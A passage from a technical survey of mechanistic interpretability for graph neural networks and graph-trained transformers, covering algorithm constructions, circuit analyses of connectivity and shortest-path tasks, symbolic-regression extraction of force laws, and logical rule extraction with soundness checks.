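In the row 1–2–3–4, let one unit of current enter at node 1 and leave at node 4. Starting from zero with $\delta = 1/4$, the estimates are:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
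|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| After layer 2 | 0.44 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.44 |
| After layer 3 | 0.59 | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.59 |
| Correct voltages | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Nodes 2 and 3 are still at zero after the first layer. Although every node could attend to every other, these weights move information only one edge per layer, as a GNN does.

Cheng and colleagues proved that after $L$ layers the error is at most

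$$\frac{e^{-\delta L \lambda/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\,\|\psi\|,$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $\Delta$, and $\delta$ is at most one divided by the largest. In the example $\lambda$ is about 0.59, so 72 layers are enough to guarantee an error below 0.01.

A second construction needs far fewer layers because attention can multiply a matrix by itself. With $M = I - \delta\Delta$, the solution is $\delta(I+M)(I+M^2)(I+M^4)\cdots\psi$, and each layer squares the latest power of $M$ to get the next factor. The bound becomes $e^{-\delta 2^L\lambda}/\lambda$ times the length of $\psi$, and six layers are enough in the example. But each node's state must hold whole rows of these matrices, so its length grows with the number of nodes.

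They also constructed weights that find eigenvectors of the Laplacian $\Delta$ by subspace iteration. This algorithm repeatedly multiplies $k$ vectors by $\Delta$ and makes them perpendicular again. The vectors gradually turn towards the eigenvectors with the $k$ largest eigenvalues. Each round takes one layer for the multiplication and $k$ layers to make the vectors perpendicular. Using $\mu I - \Delta$ instead of $\Delta$, with a large enough constant $\mu$, gives the eigenvectors with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues.

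### How closely trained models matched the construction

Cheng and colleagues then trained linear transformers on random graphs with ten nodes and random resistances. As they added layers, the error in the voltages fell roughly exponentially, as the gradient-descent construction predicts. They departed from the theory by rescaling the states after every layer, because training was very difficult beyond five layers without this. The trained models therefore gave the voltages only up to a constant factor.

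The matching error curve is weak evidence that the weights match. Any method that removes a fixed share of the remaining error at each layer would give the same curve.

The eigenvector experiments tested a more specific prediction, because subspace iteration finds some eigenvectors faster than others. When Cheng and colleagues trained the model to output all ten eigenvectors, it was generally more accurate for those with larger eigenvalues, except for the second-smallest. When they trained it to output only the eigenvectors with the five smallest eigenvalues, it was more accurate for the smaller ones. Each order fits one of the constructions, so the experiments were unlikely to contradict the theory. Comparing the attention scores in a trained layer with the Laplacian of the input graph would be a more direct check.

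In another experiment, the output of a small linear transformer replaced the Laplacian eigenvectors as the positional encoding in a graph transformer that predicts a property of molecules. On the ZINC dataset, the loss was 0.286 without an encoding, 0.201 with the eigenvectors and 0.138 with the learned encoding, which added only 488 parameters. On QM9, which has smaller molecules, the loss was nearly the same with the eigenvectors (0.227) as with the learned encoding (0.221). The improvement on ZINC suggests that the learned encoding contained something other than those eigenvectors, though we can't determine what it was from the proofs.

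### A network that could have learned the algorithm

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025; first posted as *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*) studies both what a transformer can learn and what it does learn when trained to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether any path joins them. The input is the graph's adjacency matrix $A$, with 1s on the diagonal. The entry $(A^k)_{ij}$ counts the $k$-step walks from $i$ to $j$, where a step may stay at the same node, so it is positive exactly when the nodes are at most $k$ edges apart.

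For their proofs they used a "disentangled" transformer, which stores each layer's output in new coordinates instead of adding it to the old state. If $h$ holds the states of all $n$ nodes, a layer computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h\,W\,h^\top\big)\,h .$$

The initial state contains $A$. If $W$ is the identity, the first layer computes $A^3$ and the second computes $A^9$. A network with $L$ layers can therefore solve the task on every graph whose connected nodes are at most $3^L$ edges apart. Ye and colleagues also proved that every $L$-layer network with non-negative weights fails on some graph with two nodes $3^L + 1$ edges apart.

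Trained networks had the same limit, even though nothing forced their weights to be non-negative. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 edges apart, but neither was reliable at greater distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges.

But transformers that could represent the algorithm didn't always learn it. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. On new graphs of the same kind, the networks got every pair of nodes right almost every time. They almost never did so on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or cliques (groups in which every node is joined to every other). A two-layer network could in principle solve these graphs, since the longest distance in a ten-node chain is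 9. Adding layers didn't help.

### Degree counts and true connectivity

The weights of the disentangled transformer reveal what else it can learn. The numbering of nodes is arbitrary, so Ye and colleagues considered weights that treat all nodes alike, and proved that these have the form

$$W = C \otimes I_n + D \otimes J_n ,$$

where $I_n$ is the identity, $J_n$ is a matrix of ones, and $C$ and $D$ are small matrices of coefficients. The operation $\otimes$ makes a copy of $I_n$ or $J_n$ for each coefficient and multiplies it by that coefficient.

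The term with $I_n$ in the middle scores a pair of nodes by an entry of $AI_nA = A^2$, which is positive only if the nodes are within two edges of each other. The term with $J_n$ in the middle uses an entry of $AJ_nA$, which is the product of the two nodes' degrees (counting the 1 on the diagonal). This second score doesn't depend on whether the nodes are connected, but it works fairly well on random graphs because nodes with many edges tend to belong to the same large connected component.

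A seven-node graph is enough to show the difference. Nodes 1 to 4 form the usual row 1–2–3–4, and nodes 5, 6 and 7 form a separate triangle. Counting the diagonal, nodes 1 and 4 have degree 2 and the others have degree 3.

| Pair of nodes | Connected? | Product of degrees | Three-step walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Yes | 9 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | No | 6 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | No | 9 | 0 |

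A degree heuristic predicts that two nodes are connected when the product of their degrees is above some threshold. Any threshold low enough to include the pair (1, 4) also includes (1, 5) and (2, 5), which have no path between them, so no threshold classifies all four pairs correctly. The number of three-step walks between two nodes does classify all four correctly, and a single layer can compute it.

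### How the training data decides

Ye and colleagues traced the failure to training pairs that are connected but too far apart for the network. The correct answer for such a pair is "connected", but the matrix powers give it a score of zero. Only the degree term can raise the score, so training strengthens that term. Training on disconnected pairs weakens it, because it raises their scores too.

This suggests training without graphs that are beyond the network's limit. In a one-layer disentangled transformer trained this way, almost all of the squared weight was in the algorithmic term. A standard two-layer transformer trained only on graphs with distances up to 9 generalized to the two chains and also performed better on the two cliques.

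The limit can also be too strict. For a one-layer network, which can reach 3 edges, training on distances up to 3 worked best. With a limit of 2, the network failed on longer chains, and with a limit of 4, it had difficulty learning the algorithm. Including a few training graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

The researchers could measure the two terms directly in the disentangled transformer's weights. The evidence for standard transformers is mainly that training on the restricted data improved generalization, so these models may use a different procedure with the same limit. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* also found that small transformers could learn to search graphs when given the right training distribution.

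Whether transformers learn connectivity also depends on the type of graph. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers were almost perfectly accurate on grids but failed to generalize on disconnected chains. The paper suggests this is likely because a few coordinates are enough to describe a grid. For example, if every edge in a grid points right or down, a node can reach any node that is neither above it nor to its left. A network could therefore determine connectivity by comparing coordinates, without following any path. The paper did not identify a circuit that does this.

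### Degrees, rings and distances in a trained encoder

The closest study to a circuit analysis of a graph transformer is by Shin, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*. They trained a T5 encoder, a standard text architecture, on sequences of node and edge tokens. It learned three tasks: counting a node's neighbours, deciding whether a node is in a ring, and finding the shortest distance between nodes. They studied it with linear probes and activation patching. (This was patching proper, not the gradient estimate that He and colleagues used on message-passing networks.)

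The row of four nodes shows how patching can work on tokens. We replace the edge token for 3–4 with one for 2–4, which gives node 2 three neighbours instead of two. The sequence keeps its length, so every token has a counterpart in the altered graph. We then copy node 2's state after an early layer from the altered run into the original one. If the network now predicts three neighbours for node 2, the copied state contained the node's degree and later layers used it.

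Shin, Jeong and Han found that signals resembling a node's degree appear in the shallow layers for all three tasks. The network uses these signals directly to count neighbours and combines them in different ways for the other two tasks.

An early degree signal is a natural first step, since a node's degree is the number of edge tokens that mention it. But given the connectivity results, the signal could be the start of an algorithm or the basis of a shortcut. Finding it isn't enough to tell which, because that depends on how later layers use it.

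For ring membership, the result looks more like a shortcut. The network gathers evidence about which nodes are not in rings instead of building a circuit that detects cycles. It could, for example, start by removing nodes with a single neighbour, which can't be in a ring. This may leave other nodes with a single neighbour, which can't be in a ring either. In a molecule whose rings only have chains hanging off them, repeating this step eventually leaves exactly the ring atoms.

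If the network does something like this, we can predict where it would fail. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 5, 6 and 7 form another, and node 4 is joined to nodes 3 and 5. Node 4 isn't in a ring, but every node has at least two neighbours, so the procedure would remove nothing and wrongly put node 4 in a ring. Similar structures are common in chemistry. In diphenylmethane, for example, a single carbon atom links two rings. A network that detected cycles would classify that atom correctly.

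For shortest distances, the interventions supported an account in which early layers collect information about each node's surroundings, a single attention head copies adjacency (which nodes are neighbours), and later layers refine this into something like a distance. The head is a specific, testable part of a circuit, but knowing a node's neighbours gives only the distances of 1. The harder part is combining edges into longer routes, and "refinement" doesn't yet specify an algorithm for that.

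The researchers have also changed their description. An earlier abstract, about a TokenGT-style encoder, described a single head in the middle of the network whose behaviour resembled selecting a breadth-first search tree. That would be a much larger part of the solution than copying adjacency. Patching can locate a head that matters, but identifying what it does takes further experiments, such as checking whether its output changes when we alter an edge several steps away. A head that only copies adjacency shouldn't respond to that edge, unless earlier layers have passed the information along.

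*Backward Chaining Circuits in a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Reasoning Task* gives a more complete, earlier account in a simpler setting. It studied a transformer that finds paths in trees, and supported its account with both correlations and interventions. The network uses backward chaining, which means it starts from the goal and steps back towards the start. It repeats a similar step in successive layers, so the number of layers limits how long a path it can follow, and it stores intermediate results at certain tokens. This is easier in a tree than in a general graph because each node has only one parent, and so only one way back.

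### Shortest paths from spectral coordinates

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, found evidence of a quite different method. They trained two-layer language-model-style transformers to write out a shortest path, one node at a time, from a list of edges. The graphs had 3 to 10 nodes, and none of the test graphs appeared in training. The best model reached 99.42% accuracy, but one-layer models couldn't learn the task.

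A marker token follows each edge in the list. Cohen and colleagues compared these tokens' states after the first layer with positions computed from the graph without using the transformer. They built the line graph, which has a node for each original edge and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint, and used its Laplacian eigenvectors to give each original edge a position. Distances between the tokens' states correlated at 0.92 with distances between these positions.

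In the second layer, some heads attended to edges containing the current node, meaning the node that the path had reached, and others to edges containing the target. Attention was scaled so that the largest value in each example was 1. In the model with four heads, the average attention was 0.75 on edges containing the current node and 0.03 on other edges. For the target head, the averages were 0.87 and 0.04. The separation was much weaker in the model with two heads, where the averages for the current node were 0.83 and 0.28.

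The researchers combined these observations into an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, it compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the target, finds the closest pair in spectral coordinates, and moves along the pair's edge at the current node.

An example is a ring of five nodes, with the path going from node 1 to node 3. Two eigenvectors place the five edges at equal intervals around a circle, whose radius we can set to 1. Node 1 has the edges 1–2 and 5–1, and node 3 has 2–3 and 3–4.

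| Edge at node 1 | Distance to 2–3 | Distance to 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.18 | 1.90 |
| 5–1 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

The smallest distance is between edges 1–2 and 2–3, so the path moves to node 2. Node 2 and the target share edge 2–3, so the distance is now zero and the path reaches the target. Unlike Bellman–Ford, the algorithm never adds up route lengths.

This algorithm, run without the network, found a shortest path in 99.32% of the test cases, almost the same as the network's accuracy. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and Cohen and colleagues used more for the rest. They report how many eigenvectors the algorithm needed to succeed on each graph, which suggests that they chose the number after checking the answer. If so, 99.32% is the share of cases in which some number of eigenvectors works, and a procedure that fixed the number in advance could be less accurate.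 Checking whether the network and the algorithm fail on the same graphs would also help show whether the network uses this algorithm, because two different methods can both be right 99% of the time.

The correlation could also arise if the network stored ordinary distances, because edges that are close in spectral coordinates are usually only a few steps apart. Comparing how well the two kinds of distance predict the network's states would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers also averaged the network's distances over 100 shuffled versions of each graph, because an edge's token can't attend to edges that come later in the list. But the network has to find a path from a single ordering, in which its coordinates may be much less accurate.

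Cohen and colleagues tested one prediction of the theory. The Laplacian of the line graph has one row per edge, and a ten-node graph can have 45 edges, so they expected the network to need a hidden layer wider than 45 neurons. Networks with 64 or more neurons per layer learned the task, and one with 32 didn't. The 32-neuron network did learn it when graphs were limited to 15 or 25 edges, but not when the limit was 35. These results fit the theory, but other methods that store information about every edge might have a similar limit.

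El and colleagues' work on aggregated attention and Zhang and colleagues' work on sink tokens illustrate why the attention patterns don't supply the missing evidence. An intervention would be more convincing. If we moved one edge's state closer to the target's edges in the spectral coordinates, the network should switch to that edge, even when it leads to a longer route.

### Tracing circuits through an edge list

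In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) looked for mechanisms shared by several tasks. They trained small, five-layer versions of GPT-2 from scratch on graphs written as edge lists. The tasks were to find a path, to find a path when the nodes have attributes, and to find substructures such as triangles. Accuracies ranged from 92% to 99%.

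Circuit tracing, a method developed for language models, starts by training transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing that input. Researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output for one input to the model.

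The traces showed what Dai and colleagues call token merging, in which the network combines tokens that together form a relevant structure. In one example, the path runs from node 4 through node 5 to node 7. When the network was about to output "5", the trace showed it combining the edges 4–5 and 5–7. To measure how common this is, they computed

$$S_E = \frac{N_{\text{select}}}{N_{\text{pred}}},$$

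where $N_{\text{pred}}$ is the number of tokens that the trace picked out and $N_{\text{select}}$ is the number of those that are real evidence for the answer. If a trace picks out ten tokens and nine belong to edges on the path, $S_E$ is 0.9. On the graphs with attributes it was 0.94, and most of the merging happened in layer 3.

This score can be high even if the trace misses most of the relevant tokens, because it is calculated from only the tokens the trace picked out. It also needs a comparison with randomly chosen tokens, particularly on small graphs, where a large share of the edges may be relevant.

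The networks merged edges in later layers when the graphs were denser. When the underlying graph had 40% of all possible edges, they combined many of the relevant edges in layers 1 and 2. At 60%, they relied more on layer 3. This may be because denser graphs have longer edge lists, rather than because of density itself. A ten-node graph, for example, would have about 18 of its 45 possible edges at 40% density and 27 at 60%. Padding the shorter lists with irrelevant tokens would help separate the two effects.

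### Remembering the training graph

The other mechanism, structure memorization, comes from the way Dai and colleagues made their data. Every training example was a piece of the same large graph, and the nodes kept their numbers. If nodes 12 and 31 are neighbours in one example, they are neighbours in the large graph, and the network can memorize that edge.

To test for it, the researchers gave the network a single node number and no edges, then checked which nodes it predicted next. Precision is the share of predicted nodes that are neighbours in the large graph, and recall is the share of the given node's neighbours that the network predicts. Networks with hidden layers of 96 and 192 neurons both had high precision, and their overall recall was similar. In the smaller network, the information about neighbours was spread over several layers, while in the larger one the initial embeddings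 of the node numbers already covered all the neighbours.

A network can memorize a graph instead of reading the edges in its input. In one experiment, the large graph had only ten nodes, and each example left out 40% or 60% of its edges. Early in training, the network could find paths in the large graph perfectly when given only the start and end. It learned more slowly to use only the edges in the example. Suppose the large graph contains the edge 4–7, but the example includes only 4–5 and 5–7. A network that relies on the memorized graph answers "4, 7", which is wrong for this example.

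With a large graph of 50 nodes, the network memorized more slowly and learned to use the supplied edges sooner. Even then, some of its paths used edges that were in the large graph but not in the example. It also found valid paths of more than ten steps after training only on short ones.

Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal this strategy if the test examples came from the same large graph. Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by renumbering the nodes at random, so a pair of numbers had no fixed meaning. Renumbering the nodes in Dai and colleagues' test examples would show how much of the 99% accuracy on paths depends on memory.

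Their traces are also descriptive. Researchers build an attribution graph from the transcoders' approximation of the network, so they need to confirm the graph by intervening on the network itself. Dai and colleagues call for more thorough study of the effects and limits of circuit tracing.

### Inputs that separate the explanations

The accounts of how these networks find shortest paths differ. In one, a head copies adjacency information and later steps refine it. In another, the network navigates by spectral coordinates, and in a third it uses a mixture of merging edges and remembering them. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the networks had different inputs, outputs and training data. An encoder that attends to the whole graph at once can use methods that are unavailable to a network that reads edges one after another.

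For any one network, several of these methods could give the same high accuracy on familiar graphs. They should fail on different inputs:

| Possible method | Where it works | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix powers with $L$ layers | Nodes up to $3^L$ edges apart | Nodes at the ends of a chain of $3^L + 1$ edges |
| Degree heuristic | Most pairs in random graphs | Two separate cliques |
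| Spectral navigation | Most small graphs | Graphs where the edge nearest in spectral coordinates leads to a detour |
| Memory of the training graph | Pieces of that graph | The same pieces with the nodes renumbered |
| Removing nodes with one neighbour, to find rings | Rings with chains hanging off them | A node linking two rings |

A six-node ring and two separate triangles make a useful pair for patching. If the ring's nodes are numbered 1 to 6 in order, replacing the edges 3–4 and 6–1 with 1–3 and 4–6 turns it into two triangles. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, so their tokens match up one to one, and every node has two neighbours in both. A path joins nodes 1 and 4 in the ring but not in the triangles.

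A network that relies only on node degrees must give the same answer for the ring and triangle graphs. If a network answers correctly for both, a researcher can copy the output of one attention head from the ring run into the triangle run. If the network then predicts that nodes 1 and 4 are connected, the head's output must contain information about the edges beyond the degrees.

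## Extracting formulas and logical rules

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter, but someone still has to work out what those parts compute. Another approach replaces the network, or one of its functions, with a formula, a rule or a decision tree that people can read. The replacement may describe the network's computation, or it may only produce similar outputs.

### Fitting a formula to the messages

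Message passing has much the same form as Newtonian mechanics. The forces on a particle add up, and their total determines its acceleration. In a GNN that simulates particles, the message function takes the positions, masses and charges of two particles, the layer sums the messages, and the update function turns the total into an acceleration. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, asked whether the learned messages were forces and whether a program could write them as a formula. Their procedure has four steps:

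1. Train the GNN to predict accelerations, while limiting how many numbers each message can use.
2. Find the message component that varies most, and record the message function's inputs and outputs on 5,000 examples.
3. Search for a short formula that reproduces those outputs.
4. Put the formula in place of the learned function and refit its constants to the data.

The third step is symbolic regression. A program keeps a population of formulas, mutates and recombines them, and reports the most accurate one at each level of complexity, which is roughly the number of symbols. It then picks the formula with the highest score,

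$$-\frac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta\, \text{complexity}},$$

where both changes are relative to the next simpler formula. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, give an example from a repeat of this experiment. The best formula of complexity 16 had a loss of 0.0260, complexity 18 brought this down to 0.0128, and complexity 20 only reached 0.0125. The score is 0.35 for the second formula and 0.01 for the third, so the program stops at 18.

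Training a GNN first makes the search feasible because formulas for the message function and the update function can then be searched for separately. If each function has a billion candidate formulas, this means considering two billion formulas instead of 10¹⁸ pairs. When Cranmer and colleagues ran the search directly on the raw particle data, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted badly.

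They simulated four or eight particles in two and three dimensions. The table covers four laws (springs, electric charges, and attraction proportional to $1/r$ or $1/r^2$), each in 2D and 3D. The $R^2$ measures how well a linear combination of the true force components fits the messages.

| Limit on the messages | $R^2$ with the true force | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (100 components) | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 of 8 |
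| As many components as dimensions | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| $L_1$ penalty on the messages | 0.98 to 1.00, but under 0.01 for charges | 6 of 8 |
| Penalty for differing from random noise | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 of 8 |

Accuracy didn't indicate which networks had readable messages. For springs in two dimensions, the prediction error was 0.047 without a limit and 0.045 with the $L_1$ penalty, but only the penalized network's messages matched the forces. The last row is also less certain than it looks, because the paper counts three-dimensional springs as a success there but elsewhere gives the same case as an example of failure, with a formula that leaves out the distance $r$. The two results came from different search programs.

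### Why a message may be a disguised force

For springs in two dimensions, the program found a formula equivalent to

$$0.60\,\Delta x\Big(1 - \frac{1}{r}\Big) + \Delta y\Big(1.36 - \frac{1.37}{r}\Big) - 0.0025,$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances between the particles along each axis. This is very nearly $(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)(1 - 1/r)$. The true force has the components $\Delta x\,(1-1/r)$ and $\Delta y\,(1-1/r)$, up to a constant, so the message component is a mixture of the two.

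Cranmer and colleagues explain why this should happen. Let $f_k$ be the force from neighbour $k$, $e_k$ the message, and $\phi$ the update function, and ignore mass. If the network is right for a single neighbour, $\phi(e_k) = f_k$. If it is also right for several, then

$$\phi\Big(\sum_k e_k\Big) = \sum_k f_k = \sum_k \phi(e_k),$$

so $\phi$ must be linear in the messages. When a message has as many components as the force, $\phi$ can be inverted, and each message is a linear transformation of the force.

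Suppose the forces on a particle are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and each message contains the sum and the difference of a force's two components. The messages are (1, 1) and (2, −2), which add up to (3, −1). The update function takes half the sum and half the difference of these two numbers to get (1, 2), the correct total force. This network makes the same predictions as one that sends the forces themselves, so training does not favour either network unless a penalty does.

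The argument assumes that the network is correct for any number of particles, but each network trains on a fixed number. With four particles, each receives three messages, so if every message contains an extra 0.1, the update function can subtract 0.3. The error would show only if the number of particles changed. This may be why many of the fitted formulas end in a small constant.

The update function also receives the particle's own mass, so the messages can differ from the forces in another way. For the $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ laws, the force is proportional to both masses, but Tan and colleagues found that the formulas contained only the mass of the particle sending the message. They point out that the messages could be accelerations, which the update function only has to pass on. For springs and charges, the force doesn't depend on the receiver's mass, and the successful formulas they print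 for those simulations also omit it. The message function therefore seems to learn whichever quantity doesn't require the receiver's mass, which is the force in some simulations and the acceleration in others.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. The data came from a simulated universe with 215,854 halos. With an $L_1$ penalty, only one message component stayed active, and the resulting formula was

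$$\hat\delta_i = \frac{S_i}{C_3 M_i + C_2} + C_1, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_j + C_4}{(C_6\, r_{ij})^{C_7} + C_5},$$

where $M$ is a halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ the distance between two halos, and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, which adds up the mass within a fixed radius.

Like the hand-designed formula, the new one in effect adds up nearby mass within a radius. Its fitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, so a neighbour's contribution drops from 89% of its maximum at 10% below that radius to 13% at 10% above it. However, its radius is fitted to the data, and it has seven constants instead of three. Fitting the radius in the hand-designed formula as well would show how much of the improvement comes from the new form.

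In another test, the researchers hid the densest 20% of halos during training. The network had an error of 0.063 on the training halos and 0.142 on the hidden ones, while the formula had errors of 0.081 and 0.089. The formula generalized better, but because its error on the hidden halos was so different, the network must have been computing something else there, so the formula isn't an accurate description of it. Step 4 widens the gap between the formula and the network, because it refits the constants to the data and not to the network.

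### Later tests of the method

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, moved from simulations to 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their design removes the ambiguity about what a message means. The network adds up the messages to a body and divides by one learned number for that body to get its acceleration, with no learned update function. It also makes the message from body A to body B the negative of the message from B to A. Accelerations would break this rule, since the Earth accelerates far less towards the Moon than the Moon does towards the Earth. The messages therefore have to act as forces and the learned numbers as masses.

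Symbolic regression then returned Newton's law of gravitation. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. Replacing the message function with the formula and refitting the masses reduced the error to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The masses were least accurate for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Venus, which has no moons.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they had to build in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. Their result shows that the method can find a missing force law in real data when the rest of the mechanics is supplied.

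Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four laws in two dimensions, trying to recover both message components for each law, eight in total. Limiting the messages to two components again succeeded every time, and the $L_1$ penalty succeeded on six of the eight. The noise penalty succeeded on four. It had worked for $1/r$ but not $1/r^2$ in 2020, and in 2026 it worked for $1/r^2$ but not $1/r$. Unlimited messages, which had never worked in 2020, also succeeded on four.

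Tan and colleagues also introduced a method that prunes the least variable message components during training. It recovered the right form for all eight, apart from small flaws such as a missing $\Delta y$ term. They say it doesn't require knowing the number of dimensions in advance. But they also describe pruning until the number of components matches the system, so a user with an unfamiliar system would need another way to decide when to stop.

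A search can fail even when the network has learned the right law. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) used a different kind of network to learn a force that depends on three particles at once. Given only the three distances between the particles, the search found a best formula with an $R^2$ of about 0.4 against the true law. When the cosines of the angles in the triangle formed by the particles were added as inputs, the search recovered the law exactly. The distances determine these cosines, but the search couldn't construct them within its budget. The researchers had first run the search on the true law to confirm that it could succeed, which is a useful control for any study of this kind.

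Formula extraction has succeeded most clearly when the correct answer was already known and researchers found a formula for every learned function. *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) fitted formulas to both the message and update functions of a GNN trained on heat flow. Combined, the formulas exactly matched a standard numerical method for the problem.

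### What a GNN can express in logic

For networks that answer yes or no, logical statements are more natural to extract than formulas. The relevant logic is C², which combines node attributes and edges using "and", "or", "not" and counting phrases such as "at least two nodes". Each statement can use only two variables but can reuse them.

One such statement is "this node has at least two neighbours that have no red neighbour". In the row of nodes 1–2–3–4, with only node 1 red, we can evaluate it from the inside out:

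| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of red neighbours | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has no red neighbour | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Number of neighbours with a "yes" | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| At least two | no | yes | no | no |

Each count is a sum over neighbours, which one message-passing layer can compute. A small network can then test whether a count $c$ is at least two by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c-2)$, which is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. Two layers are therefore enough for this statement.

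Barceló and colleagues proved theorems about this correspondence in 2020, which *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (Pluska, Welke and colleagues, 2024) summarizes. For any classifier that C² can express, there is a GNN that computes it by pooling information from the whole graph. Without that pooling, the first-order statements that GNNs can compute are exactly those in which every counting phrase refers to neighbours. These GNNs can't check, for example, whether the graph contains a red node.

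Stating that a node is in a triangle takes three variables, so C² can't express it. GNNs can also compute properties that first-order logic can't express, such as having more red neighbours than blue ones. Like the earlier proofs about transformers, these theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

### Checking a rule on a small graph

A knowledge graph stores facts such as "Ann directed F" and "F is a film", and GNNs can predict facts that are missing from it. Datalog is a language for writing if–then rules about such facts:

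$$\mathrm{Directed}(x,y) \wedge \mathrm{Film}(y) \rightarrow \mathrm{Director}(x).$$

A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible graph, the network predicts everything the rule implies. A sound rule describes the network's predictions and may still be false about the world. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) note in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* that some earlier methods extracted rules that weren't sound for the models they came from.

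Testing a network on every graph is impossible, but in work that began in 2021, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues showed that testing it on one small graph is enough if the network is monotonic. Such a network has no negative weights and pools with a maximum or a sum, so adding facts can never lower its outputs.

Suppose a network's score for "director" is the number of films a person directed, and the network predicts "director" when the score is at least 0.5. To check the rule above, we build a graph with only the two facts the rule requires: Ann directed F, and F is a film. The score is 1, so the network predicts that Ann is a director. Any graph that meets the rule's conditions contains a copy of this small graph under other names. The score doesn't depend on names, and adding facts can't lower it, so the rule is sound.

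The check must include cases where two variables refer to the same thing. Suppose the threshold is 1.5, and the rule requires that $x$ directed the films $y$ and $z$. If the films are different, the score is 2 and the rule passes, but if $y$ and $z$ are the same film, the score is 1 and the rule fails. Adding the condition that $y$ and $z$ are different makes the rule sound.

The argument fails if the network has a negative weight. Suppose the network also subtracts 0.4 for every film a person acted in. The small graph still gives a score of 1, but if Ann acted in two films, her score falls to 0.2 and the network no longer predicts that she is a director. The rule still implies that she is, so it isn't sound, even though it passed on the small graph.

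### Ordinary networks with no sound rules

Morris and colleagues extended the check to networks with negative weights by following the signs of the weights through the layers for each output separately. If this shows that an added fact can never lower an output, the small-graph check is still valid for rules about that output. They also look for a pattern of extra nodes that lowers the output further with every copy attached. If one exists, enough copies will cancel any prediction of that output, so no rule with that conclusion can be sound.

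They trained two-layer relational GNNs, which have separate weights for each edge type, on knowledge graphs with the consequences of known rules added. They compared these ordinary networks with ones whose negative weights they reset to zero after each training step. WN and FB are two standard knowledge graphs.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, no negative weights | Known rules sound, ordinary | Known rules sound, no negative weights |
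|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN, simple rules | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0% | 98% |
| FB, simple rules | 98.9% | 99.7% | 0% | 52% |
| WN, simple rules and rules with "not" | 89.0% | 66.9% | 0% | 52% |
| WN, branching rules and rules with "not" | 83.3% | 62.7% | 0% | 50% |

The simple rules have the form "if $x$ and $y$ have relation R, they also have relation S". The ordinary networks had no sound rules in any experiment, because extra facts could cancel any of their outputs. Removing negative weights didn't reduce performance when the data followed simple rules, but it lowered it by more than 20 percentage points when some rules contained "not", because a monotonic network can't drop a prediction when an exception appears. In the last two rows, the percentages of sound rules count only the rules without "not".

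A compromise was to set small weights to zero until added facts could no longer lower more than half of the outputs. On the data in the third row, this gave 69.6% accuracy and made 30% of the known rules sound.

On three standard benchmarks without added rules, the monotonic networks were 1 to 32 points more accurate on the test data. Morris and colleagues attribute this gap partly to having too little validation data to choose a good threshold, so the gap isn't good evidence that monotonic networks are better in general.

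Soundness is a very strict standard. A network can follow a rule on every realistic graph and still fail this standard if adding a thousand strange facts would cancel the prediction. The ordinary network's 99.7% accuracy suggests that it did follow the simple rules on the test data. Counting the extra facts needed to cancel a typical prediction would show how fragile the rule is, and Morris and colleagues suggest relaxed definitions of soundness as future work. The analysis also leaves out a common step in these networks, dividing the sum of messages by the number of neighbours, which limits the effect of extra copies of a pattern.

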